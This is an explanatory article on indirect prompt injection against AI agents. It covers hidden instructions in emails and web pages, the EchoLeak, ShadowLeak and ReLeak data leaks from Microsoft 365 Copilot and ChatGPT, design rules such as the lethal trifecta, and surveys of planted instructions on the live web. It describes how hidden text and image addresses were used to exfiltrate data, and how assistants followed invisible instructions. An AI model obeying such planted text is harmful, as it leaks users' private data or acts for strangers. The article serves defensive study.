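# Security risks when AI agents read from outside sources

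## How reading becomes a way in

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code runner, to carry out a task for someone. Most of these tasks involve reading, and much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text or images from people who have no authority to direct it. Someone who writes a web page or an email may do so with an agent in mind. If their words change what the agent does, they gain some control over a system that may hold another person's files, passwords or money, without breaking into anything. This is an ingress risk, one that arises from what an agent takes in, although the harm often comes from what the agent then sends out.

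The best-known case is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In May 2026 six government agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned of it in joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), using web search as their example of how hostile text reaches an agent. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Commercial practice goes beyond that advice. Product teams were already building agents that complete purchases when Lawrence (2025) examined the problem in terms of browser security in *AI Injection Attacks*.

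### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it passes text to the model, reads the output and runs any tool call it finds there. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle step by step. It might start, for example, when a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox.

The agent's context is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. Before the user's request arrives, the context holds only the system prompt, where the developer describes the tools and sets some rules. The program adds the request and sends the whole context to the model. The model returns a tool call, here to fetch the unread messages. The program runs the call, gets the messages from the mail service, and adds their text to the context. It then sends the longer context to the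 model, which may return another tool call, perhaps to open an attachment, or may write the summary. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

Now suppose that one of the unread messages comes from a stranger and includes a line asking any assistant that reads it to write in rhyme. The user may well receive a rhymed summary. The mail service delivered a genuine email, the program worked as intended, and the model followed an instruction in its context, as its developers trained it to do, so no component has broken down in the usual sense. But the instruction came from the stranger rather than the user. The user need not have opened the message, or even known of it, because the program put the stranger's words into the context as soon as the tool call returned.

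A human assistant would see at once that a line in a stranger's email is not an order from the boss. A language model has less to distinguish them by, because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers can label each part, and models learn to give the labels some weight, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence and giving them weight is only a learned tendency. A processor can refuse to execute memory marked as data, but Choi and colleagues find no such enforced boundary in an agent's context.

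Even with better labels, a second difficulty would remain, because data ought to influence what an agent does. If a user asks an agent to find out when a meeting is and put it in the calendar, an email has to determine the calendar entry. A model that gave retrieved text no influence over its actions would be useless for most of the work people want from agents. The model therefore has to take the meeting time from the email while ignoring a request about rhyme in the same email. People make that distinction by judging what the user meant, and a model has to do the same, which means it can get it wrong.

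*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the fault as an inverted order of authority. In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should rank first, followed by those of the operator who runs the service, then the user's, and finally anything from the outside environment. But most agents put tool results back into the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them, and treat them as authoritative. Chu traces every attack on tool use in a body of 116 papers to this inversion. Because Chu classified the papers alone, with no second reader to check the coding, such a uniform finding calls for a little caution, but the diagnosis agrees with what others have found by experiment.

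### Where the idea came from

The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, borrowing it from an older attack on databases. Research at the time mostly assumed that the user typed the hostile prompt. But in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that once an application retrieves text from outside, an attacker doesn't need access to the application and can instead leave text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection.

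The researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, email, an address book and a memory. They fed every tool prepared content so that the tests touched no real system. They also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's new search assistant, through a browser sidebar that let it read the open page, so they could plant text in pages on their own machines rather than on the public web. In most cases the planted text kept steering the model for the rest of the session. Text that Bing Chat's filter stopped when a user typed it got through when it came from a page. In the mock applications, a planted instruction that the model had saved to memory took effect again after a reset, and an email assistant sent its planted text on to other people in the address book. With GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, planted text worked in small examples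 but lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

The paper demonstrated these attacks but did not count how often they failed, and the models are long out of date. Its taxonomy is less dated. It covers data theft, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated answers and loss of service, and is based on an attacker who can only write to a source. Choi and colleagues assume the same attacker three years later.

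People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to break its safety rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, thinks this confusion does practical harm, because a developer who thinks prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing will conclude that it is the model vendor's problem. But in indirect injection the user is the victim, and the developer made the attack possible by connecting the tools.

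### Three things hostile text can do

A planted instruction, like the request for rhyme, makes the agent do a stranger's task alongside or instead of the user's. Hostile text can also work without containing any instructions.

An agent can mistake text written by an outsider for trusted data. When a mail service returns a message, it includes both its own record, such as the sender's address, and whatever the sender wrote. The agent relies on the record to decide whom to believe. If it mistakes part of a stranger's message for part of the record, it may report that a colleague has moved a meeting when the colleague wrote nothing. The agent is still doing what its user asked, but it is relying on forged information.

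The text can also be false. The stranger writes that the office will be closed on Friday, the agent finds nothing to contradict it, and the summary gives the closure as fact. The agent has believed something untrue, even though it made no mistake about who wrote the message or whether it contains an order. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, the damage can last. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely, even after the source has gone.

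Choi and colleagues put the difference between planted instructions and planted data into a compact form. In slightly simplified notation, let the output of a model *M* depend on the instructions *I*, the trusted data *T* and the untrusted data *U*. The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. A planted instruction has worked when

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

which means that the model responds almost as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions. Planted data has passed for trusted data when

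*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

A believed falsehood fits neither line, since the text stays in *U*, where it belongs, and misleads from there.

Most defences look for instructions, so they have little to catch in an email that contains none. Choi and colleagues found that forged data succeeded in up to half of attempts against defences that kept the success rate of planted instructions below one per cent. Planting false or slanted material in a source that an agent consults is a form of poisoning, whether or not the material contains instructions. It differs from poisoning training data, which corrupts a model before anyone uses it.

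### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Computing has faced this confusion of instructions and data before, and has largely fixed it in some places. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued against expecting the same for prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* was written because many experienced security professionals were assuming that the two problems were alike.

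Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor typed into an SQL command and sends the combined string to the database. The database uses punctuation to separate the command from the visitor's value, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can get part of their input treated as part of the command. This can let the visitor read or alter the whole database through an ordinary form field.

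The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the visitor's text. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before filling the slot, and it treats the text only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can alter the command. The protection holds for every possible input, and nobody has to recognise an attack.

This was possible because databases distinguish instructions from data. As David C puts it, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Engineers could therefore build a separate channel for each. Lawrence describes comparable fixes in other systems. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which let attackers overflow a data buffer and have the machine run the result. To prevent this, processor makers added a way to mark regions of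 memory as non-executable. Web pages mix text with script, and browsers now let sites limit where script may come from. Lawrence says common language model designs lack a comparable division, but does not claim to know whether one is possible.

David C is more definite about present models, in which "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text so far, so a program has no separate place to put an email where the model could not read it as an instruction. Developers can train models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like one, mark the data as data, and try to detect attacks. These measures are worthwhile because they make attacks harder, but David C sees them all as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. Lists of forbidden phrases are the least effective, since an attacker can reword a request in endless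 ways.

David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and compares it instead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer privileges steers a highly privileged component into using its privileges for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but a language model, on this view, is an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers should assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

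The NCSC argument's premise about architecture seems right, but the step to "never" is less secure, and David C words it as a likelihood. A model could learn to tell instructions from data very well even though nothing in its design forces it to, and developers are training models to do this. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its recent models in one coding product, a result that Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wants others to confirm. But a test covers only the attacks it includes, and attackers can write new ones. Low failure rates are welcome, but they don't provide the guarantee of a parameterised query, which doesn't depend on a record of past attacks. The NCSC argument is therefore strong as a claim about guarantees, but much weaker as a claim about how rare failures can become. It also leaves room for guarantees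 outside the model, and David C points designers to work that prevents the component that reads hostile text from choosing the agent's actions.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases but few of their builders had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications before they design for prompt injection.

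### What to take away from an agent

Even if some text will always get past the model, a designer can still limit what a misled agent is able to do. Willison's "lethal trifecta", the best-known rule for this, lists three abilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The inbox agent has all three once it can send mail. A stranger can then email it an instruction to reply with private data from the inbox. Security engineers use the term exfiltration for sending private data to someone who should not have it.

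Under the rule, a designer removes any one of the three. Willison does not accept a filter as a substitute. He argues that catching 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers keep trying until something works. The warning applies to users as well as developers, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data services, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Each tool may be reasonable on its own, but a user who combines them may complete the trifecta without noticing.

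Which ability to remove depends partly on what the agent is for. An assistant without access to private data cannot do much for its owner. Untrusted content is hard to shut out, since anyone can send an email, and Lawrence points out that even a reputable website carries comments, advertisements and snippets from elsewhere. There is also no agreed list of trustworthy sites. Willison concluded in June 2026 that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. Designers still have many routes to find, because any tool that can request a web address can pass information to whoever runs that address, and so can loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

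The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses an agent that deletes files or makes a payment on a stranger's instruction. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the rule to cover such cases. It draws on both the trifecta and Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells the browser's programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version allows an agent no more than two of these in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. "Changing state" means any action that alters something, such as making a booking or deleting a file. Meta works through the choices for an email assistant and some other hypothetical products.

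| What the designer removes | Email assistant | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An internal coding agent that filters its sources by who wrote them |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Runs in a test environment with no real inbox | A research agent whose isolated browser holds no logged-in sessions |
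| Free action and communication | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel agent that asks before it books or pays |

An agent may change which two of the three properties it has during a session if the change breaks the path from hostile text to harm. For instance, it might browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently gain that access and lose the ability to communicate. In Meta's view, an agent that needs all three properties at once should not run on its own and needs a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

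Willison (2025), in the series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every permitted pair of properties "safe", including the pair of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things. An agent with that pair can do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the property concerning sensitive systems covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without it can change only things of no consequence. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule less simple, since a designer must now decide which systems matter before counting an agent's properties.

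The provision for human approval is weaker than it looks. Meta mentions users who confirm warnings blindly, and figures published by Anthropic in August 2026 and reported by Willison suggest that this is normal. Partway through a session with a coding agent, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 per cent refused it.

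Neither rule prevents an agent from passing on false information. An agent that reads strangers' email but cannot send or change anything complies with both rules, yet it can still repeat a stranger's false claim that the office is closed on Friday. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the lesser outcomes that its rule does not prevent, a fair ranking when the alternative is a stolen inbox.

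## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research department, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal an organisation's data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The flaw, which the researchers named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their employer's messages and files.

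Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, dates the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). According to both records, an attacker could use the flaw over a network without an account or any help from the victim. Microsoft has confirmed that no customers were affected, and the only known leaks happened in the researchers' demonstrations.

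Aim Security and Microsoft describe the possible damage differently. According to Aim's customer Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, an attacker could have taken anything in the model's context, including the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. Microsoft describes the exposure as "limited data" that the victim could already access, and only under certain conditions. The two descriptions are compatible because Copilot can fetch only what its user can open, though a senior manager can open a great deal.

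### How the email reached the answer

Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, and anyone can send email there. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' full account, explains that Copilot also searches the employee's stored files, internal websites and Teams chats.

The search is necessary because the model did not learn an organisation's files in training and could not hold all of them in its context. Copilot therefore relies on retrieval, which means finding stored text relevant to a question and adding it to the context before the model answers. In a common form of retrieval, a program called an encoder turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question. The system then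 compares the lists as if they were arrows in a space of many dimensions:

score(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where *q* is the list for the question and *d* the list for a passage. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two arrows point the same way. The system copies the highest-scoring passages into the context. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works in detail, and Ravia offers this scheme only as a simplifying assumption, but any search that ranks text purely by relevance has the same weakness.

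Suppose an employee asks Copilot for the budget of a product launch. Copilot's search returns a spreadsheet and some messages between colleagues. It may also return an email from a stranger if the email seems relevant. The stranger cannot know what the employee will ask, but in the researchers' demonstration, the search returned the hostile email for questions on various topics.

The model then had the stranger's instructions and the organisation's private data in the same context. It followed the instructions and wrote private details into the web address of an image in its answer. As soon as a browser displayed the answer, it requested the image, which sent the full address, including the private details, to an outside server. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image. Microsoft already had a classifier for planted instructions, a filter for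 outside links in answers and a rule about where images could load from, but none of them stopped the attack.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application, although the victim still had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. It also differed only modestly from earlier attacks. Willison, who recognised the lethal trifecta in it, called it an extended variant of a kind of data theft already seen in a dozen products. According to Aim, the earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or let the attacker get only certain kinds of data.

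### Why permissions did not help

Copilot searches on behalf of the person asking and, according to Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot, leaves out anything that person has no permission to open. A stranger's email passes this permission check because it is in the person's own inbox. The problem in EchoLeak was who had written the email, which neither the permission check nor the relevance score takes into account.

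Before the search, the email is in a mailbox under its sender's address and the spreadsheet is on an internal site, so a person who opens both can tell which came from outside. Retrieval combines passages from both into one sequence of tokens, where even the sender's address is only more text. The user also loses a chance to be careful. People who ask for a summary of a stranger's email know that the stranger's words will shape it, but they have no reason to think of the stranger when they ask about a budget.

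Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The idea is based on the principle of least privilege, that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. An email from outside the organisation has little privilege, so it should not be able to reach internal data through the model. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and Ravia's term describes the failure more exactly.

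The narrower term, scope violation, is meant to give defenders something concrete to look for. Planted instructions can come in any language, tone or subject, and Ravia says realistic examples for training a classifier are scarce. Defenders can instead check whether outside text is directing the model to internal data. Ravia compares this to the stack overflow, a kind of memory error that engineers named separately and then built a specific defence against.

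The definition depends heavily on consent, though. A salesperson might legitimately ask Copilot to answer a customer's email using the internal price list. A guardrail would again have to determine what a person meant, in this case what the salesperson had agreed to. Aim Labs has built a guardrail of this kind and recommends it to customers, so it has an interest in claiming that existing public guardrails do not work.

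### Keeping outside email out of the search

The simplest remedy is for Copilot never to retrieve the hostile email. Aim Security's page for customers describes a setting that makes Copilot ignore external email, but Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. These statements could both be true if Microsoft added the setting when it fixed the flaw, and Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added such options.

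In 2026 Microsoft began previewing a rule that stops Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation in its answers. The rule applies when the domain in the sender's address isn't one that the organisation has registered as its own. Users can still read these emails in their inboxes, but Copilot cannot find, use or summarise them. In a test for Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments. The rule also covers email that arrived before an administrator switched it on.

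This protection makes Copilot's answers worse. The same question can get a different answer from one day to the next because the search no longer includes anything written by customers, suppliers and partners. Sister companies with separate Microsoft 365 accounts count as outsiders even if they have formally linked those accounts. An administrator can apply the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, but then everyone else's Copilot still reads email from outside the company. The rule also treats all internal email as trustworthy, though some of it may not be.

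Microsoft leaves the rule off by default and has delayed its general release. In May 2026, the product roadmap from Microsoft (2026) listed the release for July 2026. By July the date was late January 2027, and in November Microsoft (2026) moved it to June 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros guessed in July that the long preview would let Microsoft measure how well the rule works and fix minor problems.

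Reddy and Gujral propose a milder version in which Copilot would sort its sources into levels of trust, answer from one level at a time, and use internal sources unless the user explicitly asked for external ones. An employee could still ask for a summary of a stranger's email, but the private files would not be in the context beside it. The user would have to give an extra instruction, and Copilot could not combine a customer's email with the internal order record, though such answers are some of the most useful an office assistant can give. The separation would also have to last for the whole conversation, because earlier questions may have left private material in the chat history.

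Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security service, tries to stop hostile email before it reaches the mailbox. Since July 2026 it has checked for planted instructions, at first as a preview. It treats any email that fails the check as phishing and quarantines it. The check is on by default for organisations with the more expensive licences. It occasionally quarantines a genuine email, and Microsoft's *MC1422060* explains how administrators can report false alarms and manage exceptions. Copilot can also read any shared mailbox that its user has access to, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that shared mailboxes receiving outside email should have the same licence.

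Office 365 for IT Pros expects many people to prefer the Defender check to the rule on external email, since the check acts earlier and doesn't restrict Copilot. The rule looks stronger against an attack like EchoLeak because it only has to read the sender's domain. The Defender check has to recognise a hostile email, and that kind of recognition failed in 2025.

### Marking where text came from

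If outside text must enter the context, a developer can at least mark it as coming from outside. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping it in tags and telling the model that nothing inside them has authority. Microsoft had already developed a more thorough version called spotlighting. Its researchers described the method in a March 2024 paper, and the company later offered it to developers as part of its Prompt Shields service.

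Spotlighting alters the outside text before the model receives it and adds a matching explanation to the system prompt. Microsoft (2025) describes three modes:

- Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the text, and the system prompt tells the model to obey nothing between the markers. Because the marker is random, a stranger writing an email in advance cannot easily imitate it.
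- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. A stranger's line about an office closure might reach the model as "The^office^closes^on^Friday", with the mark running through the whole line.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like the user's request.

Each spotlighting mode marks for the model which words came from outside, restoring some of the information that retrieval removed. The model may still follow instructions in those words, so Microsoft classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft calls a defence "deterministic" only if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

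Users never see the marks, so they would notice any downside only in the quality of the work. Microsoft says the modes differ in how easy they are to build, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the task. For instance, the model has to decode an encoded email and could misread a name or a date while doing so.

Labels can also be meant for users, and Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot tell them when an answer includes an external source. The notice would take up a line on the screen, and people may learn to ignore it. In EchoLeak, though, it would have been the victim's only hint that a stranger's email was involved, provided the retrieval system produced it rather than the manipulated model.

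### Limiting what an answer can carry out

The remaining fixes are meant to keep data from leaving even when hostile text steers the model, as it sometimes will. Microsoft now gives developers the same advice as David C, to expect successful injections and contain them. For Copilot, it requires a person to start or approve any action that could alter content or send it out. An employee can have Copilot draft an email reply, for example, but must press the button to send it. This takes little effort, but it would not have helped against EchoLeak, where displaying the answer was enough to send the data.

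Microsoft therefore also restricts Copilot's answers. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Reddy and Gujral recommend going further by allowing links only to approved sites and images only from the organisation's own services, and by scanning answers for passwords and other secrets. With these limits, a user who asks Copilot for a supplier's web page may get its name without a working link, and images from elsewhere will not appear.

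Limiting what a browser displays doesn't prevent every leak, because some agents make web requests themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and employer might have had no record of the request. ShadowLeak's discoverers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests.

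Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their table comparing the defences is theoretical. They expect that strict limits on image sources would stop the final leak and that excluding outside email by default would not. The second prediction is hard to reconcile with their own argument that EchoLeak "fails by design" if email from unknown senders is never used to answer internal questions. The argument is more convincing than the table, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

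### Three more leaks in 2026

On 3 December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three new zero-click leaks in Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each began, like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. In one leak the data left through an image in the answer, in another through a document that Copilot created, and in the third through code that Copilot ran in an environment meant to have no network access. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three. The team reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last on 15 November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

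Microsoft said in 2025 that when someone reports a flaw, it protects against the whole class of flaws, including variants. ReLeak suggests how hard that is for data leaks when an assistant keeps gaining abilities. Copilot had gained the useful abilities to write files and run code, and each gave a misled model another way to send data out. A deterministic block on one route protects only that route. All three leaks still depended on Copilot reading a stranger's email, so the rule that excludes external email should have stopped them all, at least where administrators had switched it on.

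## Instructions for AI agents found on public web pages

Someone who puts instructions for AI agents on a web page can wait for any agent to visit, whereas an attacker who sends a hostile email has to choose a target first. Several research teams searched the live web for such instructions in 2026 and found them on thousands of pages. Most are crude, and many come from site owners who are joking or who want AI companies to leave their pages alone. A small share is meant to take money or data, or to destroy files. None of the surveys documents an agent that harmed its user after reading one of these pages.

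### Why a person and an agent see different text

A web page's source code contains the page's text and code that controls how a browser displays it. The page's author can hide text from visitors by making it white on a white background, shrinking it to a single pixel, positioning it off the screen or turning off its display. The hidden text remains in the source code.

Many agents read a page's source through a text extractor instead of viewing the page as displayed. The extractor removes the code and passes the remaining words to the model. It typically ignores formatting such as color, so the model receives white text in the same form as any other text.

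In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested a home-built system of agents on a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI readers. Five were invisible to visitors: they were in a source code comment, a block with its display switched off, white text on a white background, an image's text description, and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. One instruction told the agent to claim that a £52 subscription was free, and another told it to email private configuration files to an outsider. The other four told it to run a command, write a file, create a task and start a second agent.

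The extractor dropped the comment and the image description because neither counts as page text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary text, like the collection days. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, then through a run set up like a scheduled job, and then through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the answer gave the right price and days and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none.

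Saxton doesn't rely on this result, because three requests about one page are a small test and the next page will have different wording. So once any agent in the system has read a web page, a program outside the model blocks it from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of that run.

Saxton's instructions were also easy to distrust, because a request to email configuration files does not belong on a page about bins. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with a less conspicuous request. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to prepare worked answers to an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was in the PDF's text but invisible on the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway, so text that no reader could see had changed the task. Solving it did no harm and looked like part of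 the assigned work, which probably explains the difference from Saxton's case.

What an agent can notice depends on what its tools pass to it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) gave models real web pages with planted instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instructions more often when they received plain extracted text than when they received the full source, which also includes the code that hides a sentence. Part of this difference arose only because the full source was often too long for the smaller models, which then produced nothing usable.

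Before a server sends a page, it sends short technical fields called headers, which browsers don't display but an agent's tools may pass to the model. A server can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classed the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed the survey's crawler as one. A site that can distinguish agents from people could show hostile text only to agents, and a survey based on an ordinary web archive would probably miss that text.

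### What the surveys searched

The most complete count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and got 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the team grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

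The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what people write but not for estimating how common the practice is, because the team retrieved only matches from those two services.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of the same archive, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages. Google searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place in its document, and then had people check the results. It repeated the scan on several editions and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts for this or any other category, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

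Andrews looked only at the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 edition. A header aimed at AI systems appeared on 7,959 sites, and nearly all of these headers just pointed agents to a file or service made for them. Thirty sites sent injection attempts. Signals Corps, the security company that published the survey, also read the "llms.txt" files that site owners write for language models. It checked these files on 113,457 sites and reported two injection attempts.

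Three other security companies published cases from their own monitoring. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which has twelve cases and a longer account of a scam advertisement. Forcepoint followed in April with Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two fraud campaigns. These reports cover individual pages in more detail than the large scans do, but they can't show how common such pages are. Unit 42 gives percentages without saying how many pages they describe. Adding up the cases would count some twice, because Unit 42 and Sewani both include a page with a request for $5,000, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both include a site selling running shoes.

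Khodayari and colleagues, Sewani, and Google all began by searching for known phrases, most of which tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Such a search misses instructions in pictures, most instructions in other languages, and any that a careful attacker has phrased as ordinary page content. This partly explains Google's finding that the attempts were unsophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues describe their own count as a lower bound and do not say how many more there may be.

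The researchers also sorted the instructions they found in Common Crawl by who had written them. Site operators wrote 80.6 per cent, and people who supply listings, such as job advertisements, wrote another 17.6 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent came from users' comments and posts. So the familiar worry about a stranger leaving hostile text on a respectable site applies to a small part of what the survey found, although Common Crawl holds little from the large social networks, where strangers write most of the content.

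The wording is very repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of the instructions in the larger collection. Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* noted that neither the Google team nor the Forcepoint team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, and Khodayari and colleagues saw no coordination in their data either. People copying a joke or a protest from one another would also produce shared wording. Sewani also calls an instruction to send users to the site's own address one of the most widely deployed kinds. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of a similar template, but all were on a single host.

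Planted instructions tend to stay online. The Internet Archive had copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8 per cent of those copies already contained planted instructions.

### What the planted text is for

Khodayari and colleagues inferred each instruction's purpose from its wording and allowed more than one label per instruction, so the shares in their column add up to more than 100 per cent. Unit 42 published only the three most common purposes it found.

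| Purpose | Khodayari and colleagues (of 15,387 instructions) | Unit 42 (share of its detections) |
|---|---|---|
| Pranks and nonsense output | 8,469 (55%) | 28.6% |
| Promotion in search results and reviews | 1,521 (10%) | Not published |
| Protecting content from AI systems | 4,093 (27%) | Not published |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 (20%) | Not published |
| Fraud | No such category | 9.5% (getting past AI moderators) |
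| Data theft | 13 (0.1%) | Not published |
| Destructive commands | 157 (1%) | 14.2% |
| Unclear | 2,632 (17%) | Not published |

**Pranks.** The most common template in the academic survey asks for random numbers. One of Unit 42's cases is a blog that asks for the word "cabbage" five million times, and Google found a page that asked visiting assistants to change their tone. Of the 30 sites with hostile headers in Andrews's survey, 22 sent pranks. Khodayari and colleagues class requests for nonsense as offensive, but a site owner trying to spoil a scraper's data would write the same thing, so readers can't tell the motive from the wording alone.

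Security companies sometimes treat such jokes as attacks. One blogger hid a line asking AI systems to credit the author and keep mentioning cows, which Sewani calls "semantic poisoning". The case Sewani considers the most technically sophisticated of the ten is a comment designed to make a model refuse to answer, but its label in the page source includes the words "AI funnies".

**Search promotion.** Some site owners write instructions for AI search tools to recommend a product, cite the page as an authority or write only praise. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions on 139 hosts, with demands for citation concentrated on two of them. Unit 42's examples include a spa that wanted favourable comparisons with its competitors, and a page impersonating a betting site. Google found one elaborate instruction that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Job applicants do something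 similar on a small scale, with 48 instructions on 23 hosts for screening software to favour a candidate. Sites can also promote themselves with false claims and no instructions, which none of these searches would detect.

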